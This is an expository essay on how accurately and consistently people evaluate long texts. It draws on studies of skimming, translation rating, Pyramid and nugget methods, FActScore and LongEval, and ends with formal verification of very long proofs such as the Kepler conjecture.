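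In *Skim reading by satisficing* (2011), Duggan and Payne analysed where skimmers looked and found that they spent more time on the beginnings of paragraphs, the tops of pages and the early part of the document. Duggan and Payne explain that skimmers read a passage for as long as they seem to be learning enough from it, then jump ahead. This is a sensible way to find main points, which writers tend to put first. But the parts a skimmer skips are not a random sample, so their quality may differ from that of the parts the skimmer reads. A skimmer therefore can't estimate how common errors are in the rest of the document, as someone who read randomly chosen passages could.

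Suppose a 40-page report on a drug has 160 paragraphs of 100 words each. The opening says that the drug reduces hospital admissions by 20%, and the headings are clear and in a sensible order. On page 33, halfway through a paragraph that begins "Three trials measured hospital admissions", the report mentions that the 20% figure excludes every patient who stopped taking the drug. If many of them stopped because it made them ill, the main finding may be wrong.

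Suppose a rater reads the first four pages in full and then the first 25 words of every later paragraph. That is 5,200 words, about a third of the report, and takes 21 minutes. The rater has looked at every page but has no chance of reading the sentence about the missing patients. A second rater who spends the same 21 minutes on 52 whole paragraphs chosen at random has about a one-in-three chance of reading it. (Reading it isn't the same as seeing what it means for page 1.)

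Ten raters who all skimmed this way would all miss the sentence. If each instead read their own random selection of paragraphs, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of them read it. Real skimmers are less regular and may notice a number or an odd phrase mid-paragraph. Their chance of finding the flaw is therefore above zero, but nobody knows by how much.

The skimmer would still be better than the random reader at some judgments. The skimmer can say what the report concludes, whether it answers the user's question, and whether its sections follow a sensible order. The skimmer may also notice from the headings that a topic is missing, although a topic that has a heading may still get little coverage. Skimming may be enough to reject a report, but a skimmer who accepted this one would be trusting 10,800 words they hadn't read.

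## Agreement and accuracy as length grows

People judge long work less accurately than short work for some decisions but not for others. A longer report contains more errors for a rater to miss, but it also gives the rater more evidence of how careful its author was.

### A model of missed defects

Suppose a rater has a 0.7 probability of catching each defect, regardless of whether they catch the others. The chance of catching all n defects is then 0.7ⁿ, which is 0.70 for one defect, 0.24 for four and 0.0008 for twenty. The rater still catches 70% of the defects on average, so the chance falls because there are more defects to catch, not because the rater is less attentive.

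As reports get longer, the same rater gets better at estimating how common defects are. If they know their detection rate, perhaps from planted errors, they can estimate the total by dividing the number they marked by that rate. The table shows this for reports in which one claim in 20 is wrong, assuming the rater never marks a correct claim as wrong.

| Claims | Defects | Chance of catching all | Chance of catching at least one | Typical error in the estimated defect rate |
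|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 70% | 70% | 3.3 points |
| 80 | 4 | 24% | 99% | 1.6 points |
| 400 | 20 | 0.08% | almost 100% | 0.7 points |

Length also makes it easier to tell which of two reports is more accurate. Suppose one report has twice as many wrong claims as another of the same length, and a rater picks the one with fewer claims marked wrong, guessing if they tie. The rater picks the more accurate report 78% of the time with 20 claims per report, and almost always with 400. Longer reports therefore help a developer who wants to know which of two systems makes fewer errors, even though a longer contract makes it harder for a lawyer to remove every error.

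False alarms add up the same way misses do. A rater who wrongly flags 1% of sound claims has an 18% chance of flagging at least one claim in a flawless 20-claim report, and a 98% chance in a flawless 400-claim report.

### When misses are not independent

The model assumes that a rater's chance of catching one defect is independent of whether they catch another, but in practice misses tend to come in groups. A tired rater may skip a whole page, and one who notices a wrong date may go back and check all the other dates.

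Raters following the same protocol can also differ widely in how many errors they mark. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares two groups who judged machine translations one segment (a sentence or short passage) at a time. Raters for the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) took a median of 34 seconds per segment and marked 0.65 errors on average. A more qualified group took about two and a half minutes and marked 3.34. Some of the extra marks may have been matters of taste, but taste alone can't easily explain a fivefold difference.

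Differences between raters make a perfect result more likely than the model predicts. Suppose half of all raters catch 95% of defects and the other half catch 45%, so that the average is still 70%. A rater chosen at random then has an 18% chance of catching all 20 defects, instead of 0.08%, and almost all of that chance comes from the better half. Differences between defects have the opposite effect. If every rater catches 95% of the easy defects and 45% of the hard ones, and there are ten of each, the chance of catching all 20 falls to 0.02%.

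Reading more claims doesn't correct a mistaken detection rate. If the rater assumes they catch 70% of errors but actually catches 45%, their estimate for the 400-claim report will centre on 3.2% when the true error rate is 5%. A longer report would reduce the random variation in the estimate but not this bias.

Chance also affects whether one person notices one particular error. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators mark errors in several machine translations of the same news articles. Two translations often contained the same mistake in the same words. When translators saw one translation at a time, they marked such shared errors consistently in only 27% of cases from Chinese to English and 45% from English to German. When they saw the two side by side, the figures were 68% and 79%.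 (Some inconsistency may have been justified, because the same words can be wrong in one sentence and acceptable in another.)

### Why raters may disagree more about longer texts

Raters usually have more qualities to weigh in a longer text. A 40-page report, for example, can be well sourced but badly organised and thin on one important topic. Two raters who notice all of this may disagree about which quality matters most.

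Raters may also notice different passages. Suppose a report has one excellent section and one full of mistakes, and each of two raters remembers only one section, at random. Half the time, they will remember different sections and probably give different scores. But if the report is poor throughout, they will agree whichever passages they remember.

Kappa can fall as documents get longer, even when raters are just as careful. If 5% of claims are wrong, about 64% of 20-claim reports contain an error, but practically every 400-claim report does. The right answer to "Does this report contain an error?" is then almost always yes, and kappa is low when one answer dominates. In *Frankentext* (2025), people evaluated long AI-assembled stories. Raw agreement on single stories was 67% to 97%, and the paper attributes low chance-corrected agreement to lopsided labels.

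### Studies that compare lengths

Studies that compare texts of different lengths differ on how length affects agreement between annotators, and most of them use short texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested whether six features of a text, including length, rare words and typing errors, predicted disagreement about how to label it. After accounting for differences between the papers the texts came from, only length significantly predicted disagreement among people, and no feature did among language models. By contrast, in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), people rated how subjective 1,000 texts were, and length had little relation to how much their ratings differed.

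In *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (2025), people and GPT-4 read descriptions of emotional events and guessed how the writers had appraised them. Both made larger errors on longer descriptions, even though the researchers sorted the texts into bands only 100 characters wide. However, people may write more about complicated events, which would be harder to judge at any length.

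Song and colleagues divided their segments into three groups by length and measured how much translators agreed on which of two translations was better. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement much as kappa does.

| Translation and method | Shortest third | Middle third | Longest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, one at a time | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Chinese to English, side by side | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
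| English to German, one at a time | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| English to German, side by side | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Translators who saw translations side by side while marking errors agreed most on the shortest segments, which averaged 11 to 13 words. The pattern for longer segments is unclear. For English to German, translators who saw one translation at a time agreed most on the longest segments, though these still averaged only 129 words.

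Source length may affect agreement less when raters judge one sentence at a time. In *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?* (Koh, Ju and colleagues, 2022), three people checked 4,190 sentences from summaries of scientific papers and government reports averaging more than 6,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Their agreement (kappa) was 0.52, compared with 0.58 in an earlier study of short articles. The two studies used different summaries and raters, so the small gap may not be due to length.

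Studies like these can't easily separate length from difficulty. Longer texts tend to be about harder subjects, and AI-written ones may also contain a larger share of errors. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that as models wrote longer answers, they added more speculative details and more of their facts were wrong. The time raters spend also varies widely between studies. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), professional translators took a median of 14 minutes per segment, whereas raters in WMT's 2025 English–Russian evaluation took about 68 seconds.

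Few studies isolate the effect of length, which requires putting the same passages, with the same errors, into texts of different lengths. Glenberg and colleagues did this on a small scale, and readers caught fewer contradictions in the longer versions. A similar experiment with whole reports would be far more informative than comparing long reports with short ones.

### Sentences and documents in translation

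The longest-running comparison between judging parts of a text and judging the whole comes from machine translation. In 2018 a team led by Hany Hassan reported that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did, based on ratings of single sentences. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) asked professional translators to choose between the same human and machine translations, shown either as isolated sentences or as whole articles, which averaged about eight sentences. Some raters saw the Chinese and judged whether the meaning was right, while others saw only the English and judged how well it read.

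| | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% | 0.14 |
| Meaning, whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% | 0.13 |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% | 0.13 |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% | 0.32 |

When judging meaning, the raters showed no significant preference between the human and machine translations of single sentences, but they preferred the human translation when they saw whole articles. One article was about an app that the human translator consistently called "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine translation used three different names. Each name might seem acceptable in a single sentence, but only a rater who saw several sentences could notice the inconsistency.

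When raters judged meaning, kappa was almost identical at the two levels, even though the overall verdict changed. Kappa was low because the real translations were hard to tell apart and nobody had told the raters which errors should count most. The raters were not careless. Läubli and colleagues planted items in which one translation was scrambled nonsense, and raters failed to reject only 1 of 40 such articles and 5 of 128 such sentences.

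It is harder to show that the article-level verdict was more accurate, because Läubli and colleagues assumed from the start that the human translations were better. The inconsistent names support that assumption for at least some articles. The result also comes from an old system that translated each sentence without seeing the others, so it is better evidence about evaluation than about translation today.

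In 2020, Sheila Castilho compared how well raters agreed at the sentence and document levels. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (Kim, Zouhar and colleagues, 2026) reports that raters in such early studies agreed poorly when they gave a whole document one score. As a compromise, researchers settled on showing raters the whole document but having them score each segment. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (2021) reports that putting the whole document on screen improved agreement on document scores, although raters took considerably longer.

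Kim and colleagues tested whether the compromise captures the quality of the document. Ten professional translators gave 18,420 ratings to English-to-Korean translations, scoring each segment out of 100 and marking its errors. They saw segments alone, in a document by a single translator (human or machine), or in a patchwork of segments by different translators. Patchworks averaged 86.9 and single-translator documents 86.1, even though terminology, names and level of formality could change from one segment to the next in a patchwork. Raters marked about 2.3 errors per segment in both.

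In a separate test, three raters compared 102 pairs of passages and correctly identified the coherent one as the work of a single translator 87.3% of the time. Kim and colleagues conclude that people can perceive the inconsistency but have nowhere to record it when they score one segment at a time. Läubli's raters chose between whole articles, so an inconsistent name could affect their answer. Kim and colleagues tested only one language pair and one kind of incoherence, and raters might have marked a more blatant problem.

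This experiment also shows that agreement can depend on whether scores are compared by segment or by document. When Kim and colleagues compared scores for each segment, alpha was 0.17 for isolated segments and 0.15 for segments in coherent documents. When they compared scores for whole documents, alpha was 0.15 for isolated segments and 0.19 for coherent documents. The differences are small, but context appears to lower agreement in the first comparison and raise it in the second, even though the ratings are the same.

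Another way to make judgments more consistent is to tell the judge what to look for. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Last Translation Benchmark*, call human translation scores noisy and hard to reproduce, and ask what it means for a translation to be 90% correct. Their benchmark has 3,456 difficult inputs in 109 languages, each with rules that name specific errors. In one input, two new nurses share the men's 100-metre world record, so under the Czech rule the feminine word for "nurse" is an error. A judge who would have missed the error can still apply the rule. But someone has to anticipate the error, and a translation that passes may have other faults.

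### Long factual answers

Researchers can measure accuracy more directly if they plant the errors themselves. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had a language model write pairs of long factual answers, then inserted errors into one answer of each pair. Three non-experts compared every pair. When they chose a side, they were right 76.8% of the time, meaning they picked the answer without the planted errors. They called 18% of the pairs ties, and if each tie counts as half right, their accuracy was about 72%.

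AI judges with access to web search did better. GPT-4o with a simple prompt chose correctly 63% of the time, and 81% of the time when the system could check the claims online. With a longer prompt that told it to write its own answer first, GPT-4o reached 78% without web search and 80% with it.

Findeis and colleagues didn't compare long answers with short ones, so these figures don't show that length caused the human errors. The researchers suggest that people may have been tired or short of time, or may have judged the writing instead of the facts. Specialists with time to look things up might have beaten the AI judges of 2025, but AI judges have since improved. *DeepFact* (2026) presents a checking agent that was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE on claims from research reports. Findeis and colleagues built their search tool on SAFE.

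The reference answers can be wrong too. A language model wrote both answers in each of Findeis's pairs, so the "clean" one may also have contained errors, and a person who rejected it may have had a good reason. *DeepFact* publishes a rationale for each claim's label so that others can challenge the label and the researchers can correct it.

### What published evaluations report

Readers of a published evaluation often can't tell how far to trust its human ratings. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, studied papers from computational linguistics conferences between 2023 and 2025. They used keywords and language models to narrow 9,172 papers to 1,891 that appeared to include human evaluation of long-form text. They sampled 356 of these, found that 284 met the criteria, and coded those by hand for 20 details a paper might report. Their definition of long-form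 text includes dialogue, so many of the texts were probably much shorter than a 40-page report.

Only about half of the papers included the guidelines given to raters. Agreement between raters was reported by 46% of all papers and by 51% of those that reported using more than one rater. Among papers that gave the numbers, the median was three raters and 170 samples. No paper used a power analysis to estimate in advance how many samples it needed to detect a difference of a given size.

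The median paper reported 7 of the 20 details, even though Mei and colleagues gave credit for any mention. Coding the papers was also a long-document judgment. In a trial on five papers, the coders matched the lead authors' answers to yes-or-no questions 81% of the time (kappa 0.51). The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the gaps in reporting are too large for coding errors to explain.

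By Mei and colleagues' counts, the share of papers on long-form text that used human raters rose from 61% in 2023 to 66% in 2024, then fell to 43% in 2025. The number of papers with human raters rose from 573 to 872 between 2024 and 2025, but the total number of papers on long-form text more than doubled. These counts depend on filtering by language models, and a fifth of the sampled papers did not belong in the set.

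Half of the hand-coded papers used model judges, and a fifth of those used them for some qualities that no human rated. Researchers also test model judges against human ratings, which makes it a bigger problem when papers don't report how often the human raters agreed with each other. Matching human raters 70% of the time would be a poor result for a model judge if the raters nearly always agreed, but a good one if they were like the experts who chose the same research report only 71.4% of the time.

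## Content units: judging a text piece by piece

Raters who disagree about a whole text may still agree about a single statement in it, which is one reason to have them judge a text piece by piece. A content unit is a piece of information that a rater can judge with a yes or no.

Evaluators can't find omissions by checking only units taken from the work product. To find omissions, they can take units from other people's good answers and look for those units in the work product. However, they may then never examine a false statement in the work product if the good answers don't mention it.

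### The Pyramid method

Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced the Pyramid method in 2004 to measure how much of the important information a summary contains. People who summarise the same articles choose different facts, so one model summary is a poor standard. *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) describes how to combine several model summaries.

A few people each write a reference summary of the same source. Annotators then look for information that recurs across the references, however it is worded, and make each piece a unit no longer than a clause. A unit's weight is the number of references that contain it. For example, six people summarized an industrial espionage case. All six mentioned that a manager named Lopez left GM for VW, so that unit has weight 6. Three mentioned that he left in March 1993, so the date has weight 3. Usually a few units have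 high weights and many have a weight of 1, which is why the method is called "pyramid".

To score a new summary, annotators mark the units it expresses and add up their weights. They then divide this total by the highest total possible for the same number of units. Suppose four references produce five units, with weights 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1. A summary that expresses the units weighted 4, 2 and 1 has a total of 7. The highest possible total for three units is 4 + 3 + 3 = 10, so the score is 7/10. An additional statement that appears in no reference would count as a fourth unit with weight 0 and lower the score to 7/12, even if the statement were true.

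A summary containing only the top unit would score a perfect 4/4. Nenkova and Passonneau's team therefore also uses a modified score, which divides by the highest total possible with the average number of units per reference. That average is about three here, so the one-unit summary would get 4/10.

The method needs about four or five references. In a test with ten summaries on each of three topics, one summary's score ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 0.8 depending on which single reference the researchers used. When two summaries clearly differed in quality, scoring them against a single reference ranked the worse one higher 8% of the time. With four references, this practically never happened.

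In a 2005 evaluation of summarisation systems, pairs of annotators independently marked the same summaries on six topics. They agreed moderately on which units a summary expressed, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.49 and 0.68, but the resulting scores correlated at 0.76 to 0.95. Scores can match better than the judgments behind them because different sets of units can have the same total weight. For example, two units of weight 2 add as much as one of weight 4.

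### Crowd workers and smaller units

The Pyramid method takes a lot of expert time, so later researchers simplified it. In *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation*, Shapira, Gabay and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers copy short statements from four references, then sampled 32 statements per topic, compared with the 105 units per topic that experts had extracted for the original method. Nobody merged duplicates or assigned weights, because a fact that appeared in several references was already more likely to be in the sample. Five workers judged whether each statement could be inferred from a summary, and the majority decided.

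On data from 2006, the resulting system scores correlated at 0.74 with the original Pyramid scores, compared with 0.60 for experts who gave each summary one overall rating. On data from 2005, both correlations were 0.81. When Shapira and colleagues repeated the judging for eight systems, scores changed by an average of 10%, compared with 24% in an earlier study of overall ratings by crowd workers. But for some topics the 32 statements missed important information, and systems that had included it got no credit for it.

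In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) split one reference summary per source into smaller pieces, which they call atomic content units. The researchers wrote the units, and crowd workers only decided whether each one appeared in a short summary. Agreement between workers, measured by alpha, was 0.75. When workers from the same pool rated whole summaries from 1 to 5, alpha was between 0.22 and 0.35, depending on what they compared the summary with.

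Part of that gap arises because the workers didn't have to choose the units themselves. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that different people would write different units. *QAPyramid* (2024) argues that this makes results hard to reproduce, and instead uses a fixed scheme to turn the reference into question-and-answer pairs.

A better argument for units is that the whole-summary ratings seem to have measured something other than coverage. Across 12 systems, ratings of how well summaries covered an article correlated at 0.93 with ratings by workers who saw only the summaries, and at 0.88 with summary length. Many workers may have preferred longer summaries, whatever the article said.

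### Atomic facts and nuggets

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) takes its units from the text being judged instead. Three AI systems wrote short biographies. A language model split each biography into atomic facts, which each contain one piece of information, and people corrected the split. Other people then checked every fact against Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports, which was 58% for ChatGPT at the time. Sentences would have been too large a unit, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

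Two people judged a tenth of the biographies and gave the same label to between 88% and 96% of the facts, depending on the system. If each label was as common in that tenth as in the rest, kappa was roughly 0.7 to 0.9. Min and colleagues chose biographies because most of their claims are specific and easy to check. Even so, each biography cost about $4 to evaluate, and the average length was only 110 to 155 words. At the same price per word, checking a 40-page report would cost over $400.

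The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual comparison of search systems. Since 2024 it has included answers of up to 400 words that AI systems write from retrieved documents. Assessors judge these answers by "nuggets", the facts that a good answer should contain. TREC first used this method in 2003. An assessor reads the relevant documents, lists the nuggets, marks each as "vital" or "okay", and checks which ones each answer contains. The main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer contains in full.

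Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, report that assessors took about two and a half hours per question to write nuggets from scratch and about an hour to edit a list drafted by a language model. The researchers also had a model do the whole job and compared its ranking of systems with the assessors' using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.89 when assessors had edited drafted nuggets and 0.73 when they had written their own. When systems were ranked on a single question, tau averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. The model could therefore largely reproduce the assessors' overall ranking of systems but was much less reliable for judging a particular answer.

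These figures compare software with people. They don't show how well two people would agree, because the same assessor prepared the nuggets for a question and checked the answers.

The 2025 edition used questions that were several sentences long (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). The organisers split each question into subtopics and counted a subtopic as covered if an answer fully contained at least one of its nuggets. Assessors also compared each sentence of an answer with the first document it cited to find unsupported claims.

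### The LongEval experiments

Most of these studies used texts of no more than a few hundred words, and the crowd workers only had to look for a unit in a short summary. Checking whether a summary is faithful to its source can mean searching thousands of words. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) tested whether units help with that task.

A survey of 162 papers published between 2018 and 2022 on summaries averaging at least 150 words found that 73% included no human evaluation of the long summaries. Of the 44 papers that did, 37 rated each summary as a whole and 6 rated smaller units. Only 12 reported agreement between raters, although 33 had several raters per summary. Twenty papers described human evaluation as difficult, slow or expensive.

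For the main experiment, Krishna and colleagues used 120 summaries, some written by people and some by AI systems. The summaries covered science-fiction stories of about 5,200 words and biomedical papers of about 3,100. The researchers split the summaries at conjunctions and punctuation, mostly into clauses. Three annotators judged whether the source supported each clause, and each annotator's score for a summary was the share of clauses they judged supported. Three other raters each gave the whole summary a single score. The table shows the average standard deviation between raters' scores for the same summary, on a 100-point scale.

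| Summaries of | One score for the whole | Average of unit judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |

The two methods also used different raters, and the whole-summary raters scored stories on a 100-point scale but papers on a 5-point scale. Some of the difference in spread may therefore not come from the units. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order on average. Annotators agreed fairly well on individual clauses, with a kappa of 0.74 for stories and 0.53 for papers.

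Krishna and colleagues then recalculated the scores as if each annotator had judged only a random half of the clauses. Kendall's tau between these scores and the full ones was 0.78 to 0.89, so about nine in ten pairs of summaries stayed in the same order. The spread between annotators rose by 30 to 40%. With 30% of the clauses or fewer, unit judgments of biomedical papers varied more than whole-summary scores did. Krishna and colleagues caution that a partial check may work less well on summaries with very few errors.

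Judging only half of a summary's clauses would save less than half the time, because the evaluator still has to read the whole story. At 260 words a minute, a 5,200-word story takes 20 minutes to read. If the summary has 25 clauses and each takes 41 seconds to check, checking them all adds about 17 minutes. Skipping half of the clauses would save less than a quarter of the total time.

The last experiment tested whether highlighting relevant sentences in the source would help annotators. The researchers took clauses from human-written story summaries and put an error into 50 of them by swapping a name or reversing the meaning. They mixed these with 50 unaltered clauses. Annotators saw no highlights, highlights chosen by software, or highlights chosen by the researchers.

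| Highlights | Accuracy | Kappa | Median time per clause | Median time, first five clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.71 | 41 seconds | 116 seconds |
| Chosen by software | 92% | 0.64 | 48 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Chosen by researchers | 92% | 0.63 | 40 seconds | 60 seconds |

The highlights saved time on the first few clauses, but by the later ones the annotators knew the story and no longer needed highlights. Even highlights chosen by people who knew the right passage didn't improve accuracy. In a questionnaire, annotators said highlights helped least when a clause was wrong. This makes sense because software can highlight a sentence that supports a claim, but if no such sentence exists, the annotator has to search the rest of the source to be sure. Nearly all the annotators said they had to read the whole source, and most also used keyword searches.

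Dividing a summary into clauses doesn't let every annotator check it reliably against a long story. In a trial of this kind of task, crowd workers were right 62% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. Freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time. Crowd workers could do the task that Liu and colleagues set them, but that task was simpler.

### How finely to cut

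The size of the units can change the score even if every judgment is right. Suppose a report contains the sentence "The 2019 trial in Spain enrolled 400 adults and found that the drug halved deaths", and only the claim about deaths is false. The sentence scores 0% as one unit, 50% as two clauses, and 80% as five facts (the year, the country, the number of people, their age group, and the effect on deaths). Scores from two evaluations are therefore hard to compare unless the evaluators divide the text in the same way.

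Larger units are also more often partly right. One example nugget from the 2025 TREC evaluation, that athletes' pay is "highly unequal and controversial", contains two claims. Evaluators can add a label for partial support, but raters may use it differently. In the 2024 evaluation, assessors assigned "partial support" to about 7% of the nuggets they had edited, while a language model assigned it to 19% of the same nuggets. Smaller units avoid the problem but take longer to judge. Krishna and colleagues decided that checking every name and number separately would cost too much.

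People also divide texts differently. Nenkova and Passonneau had two annotators independently build pyramids from the same references, and a summary's score on a scale from 0 to 1 differed by about 0.06 between the two pyramids. They treat smaller differences between summaries as meaningless. Annotators have far more choices about where to divide a 40-page report, and the effect on its score could be larger or average out.

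The TREC results suggest that the choice of units matters most when evaluators judge individual answers. When software both wrote the nuggets and checked the answers against them, its ranking of answers to the same question had an average tau of 0.49 with the assessors' ranking. When software checked the answers against nuggets that the assessors had edited, tau rose to 0.66. The software's nuggets also came from documents that software had selected, so how the nuggets were worded and divided may not explain all of the difference. Pradeep and colleagues suggest leaving the nuggets to people and the repetitive checking to software. Other researchers continue to automate nugget writing, and *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) generates question-and-answer nuggets for reports.

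### Units out of context

A unit such as "In March 1993" can't be judged true or false until a reader knows what happened then, so Pyramid annotators give each unit a label that restores its meaning, such as "Lopez changes employers in March 1993". Liu and colleagues repeated the subject and main point of the sentence in each unit and showed workers the full reference. In LongEval, annotators saw each clause highlighted within its summary.

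These measures restore the missing words, but units can also depend on each other. If the Spanish trial never took place, all five facts about it are wrong, and a single invention lowers the score as much as five unrelated errors. Min and colleagues let annotators mark such dependent facts as "irrelevant" instead of "not supported", but they still lower the score. This may partly explain why the later facts in a biography were more often wrong.

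Cutting can also remove a claim altogether. "Admissions fell because the hospital hired more nurses" contains two events and a claim that one caused the other. If evaluators cut it at "because" and check only the two events, both may be true even though the explanation is false. Research reports often depend on such connections, and a list of facts may include none of them. (Whether a high share of correct units makes a report good overall is a separate question.)

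### Trivial and grave errors

Min and colleagues count every fact equally, and Krishna and colleagues do the same with clauses. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, lists the equal importance of facts among the method's assumptions. If one claim in a 300-claim report on a drug is wrong, the report scores 99.7% whether the error is the year of a conference or a dose ten times too high.

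Equal weights also make it easy to raise a score by padding. A report with 240 correct claims out of 300 scores 80%. Adding 100 uncontroversial facts would raise the score to 85% without correcting any of the 60 wrong claims.

The Pyramid's weights are a partial solution. They show how many writers thought a fact worth including, not how much harm an error in it would do. All four writers might mention what a drug treats, but only one might give the dose. Weighting also requires several people to summarise the source, which would be expensive for a 900-page transcript.

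One person's opinion is enough to label a nugget "vital" in TREC, but Nenkova and colleagues point out that people disagree about which nuggets are vital. Krishna and colleagues doubt that any one scale of importance would suit every field and reader. For a particular use, it may be enough to list in advance the errors that would make the work unsafe to rely on, and report them separately from the average.

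### Does a smaller spread mean greater accuracy?

Averaging judgments of individual clauses reduces the spread between raters' scores even when their judgments are random. If annotators flipped a coin for each of 25 clauses, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 10 points, less than the 18.5 and 11.8 points for raters who gave one score to the whole summary.

The annotators in LongEval weren't guessing at random, or their kappa would have been near zero, but they could still have made the same mistakes as one another. Suppose the source supports 20 of the 25 clauses, so the right score is 80%, and every annotator accepts all 20 but notices each unsupported clause only half the time. Their scores would average 90%, which is 10 points too high, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, which is closer agreement than the real annotators reached.

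Raters who have to search a source can plausibly make the same mistakes. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 facts that annotators had marked as unsupported in one system's biographies and classed 3 of them as annotation errors. In their example, the fact was in Wikipedia, but not on the page about the biography's subject. Another annotator who looked only at that page would probably make the same mistake.

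The 93% accuracy in the highlighting experiment is better evidence that people can judge clauses correctly. But half of those clauses contained errors, all of them swapped names or reversed meanings. People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, and subtle distortions are probably harder to spot. Krishna and colleagues also didn't ask anyone to score whole summaries containing the same planted errors, so their experiments show that unit judgments made scores more consistent, but not how much more accurate the unit-based scores were than whole-summary scores.

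## Whether judgments of the parts settle the whole

A score built from clauses is useful only if good clauses make a good text. This matters most when nobody reads the whole source, because then no one can compare the score with an overall impression. Suppose a company wants to judge an AI-written summary of a 900-page court transcript. It hires 90 people, and each compares ten pages with what the summary takes from them. For their verdicts to settle whether the summary is good, four premises have to hold:

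1. People can judge each part without seeing the rest.
2. They judge the parts reliably.
3. The quality of the whole follows from the quality of the parts.
4. Dividing the work also exposes what is missing from it.

People can often judge a part without reading the whole because the part identifies whatever else they need, as when a claim cites its source. But a part doesn't always show that context is missing. If a witness gives a date on page 40 and corrects it on page 700, someone checking page 40 has no reason to look for the correction.

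Small questions are also easier to answer reliably. Annotators in the LongEval experiments judged 93% of clauses correctly. But a verdict on the whole can depend on every part, and the chance of judging every part correctly shrinks as the number of parts grows.

The third premise fits mathematical proofs best, because a proof is correct if every step is. Most reasoning outside mathematics is only probable. If a report reaches its recommendation through ten independent steps that are each 90% likely to be right, a rater could reasonably approve each step on its own, but the chance that all ten are right is about 35%.

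Dividing the work can help people notice omissions. Someone with only ten pages to read can list what matters in them and check whether the summary mentions it, whereas someone who has read all 900 will have forgotten a lot. But some details matter only when taken together. For example, a witness might hesitate slightly whenever a certain bank account comes up. That pattern could be the most important thing in the transcript, even though nobody would put a single hesitation in a summary.

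### Proofs too long to referee

*A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) defines a formal proof as one in which every inference has been checked, back to the axioms of mathematics. If every step is valid, the theorem is true, and nobody needs to assess separately how well the steps fit together. Each step names the earlier results it uses, so a checker can judge it alone, and a missing step shows up as a conclusion that doesn't follow. The remaining difficulty is checking the steps reliably.

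In 1998 Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than a pyramid of cannonballs, which fills about 74% of it. The proof combined 250 pages of argument with over 3 gigabytes of computer code and data, according to Plus Magazine. Twelve referees worked on it for four years, and Hales (2024) writes in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that they "became exhausted and quit". The chief referee then reported being 99% certain that the proof was correct, but the panel couldn't certify it completely.

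*A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) quotes an account of how referees reviewed the original proof. They checked many individual claims in detail and found them essentially correct in every case, but the full proof was published in 2006 without complete certification. Such a check would be very reassuring for most long work, but a single false step in a proof can leave the theorem unproved, however many other steps are right.

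Hales responded by starting a project to have software check a proof. The project took about 20 work years and half a million lines of code, and finished in 2014. Every inference has to pass through the core of the proof-checking program, which is only a few hundred lines long, so people can examine that core instead of the proof. The team corrected hundreds of small errors. They also rewrote the proof to suit the software, so they don't claim to have verified the 1998 version.

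People still have to read the statement of the theorem and its definitions. For the Kepler conjecture, the statement is that for every packing there is a number c such that a sphere of any radius r ≥ 1 contains at most πr³/√18 + cr² of the balls' centres. The last term allows for the edge of the sphere and matters less as the sphere grows. The team defined a packing as a set of centres at least 2 apart, because each ball has radius 1. If someone had typed 3 instead of 2, the software could have verified a correct proof of a much weaker claim.

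Errors can also enter where separate pieces are joined. The team used a second program for one part of the proof and translated its result by hand for use in the first program. Hales calls this translation the weakest link in the project.

AI systems now produce far longer proofs. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function that encodes the prime numbers. Alpöge made it with the AI model Claude. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that there is no paper, only code for the proof checker Lean. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). At ten pages an hour, reading one would take more than 12 years of full-time work.

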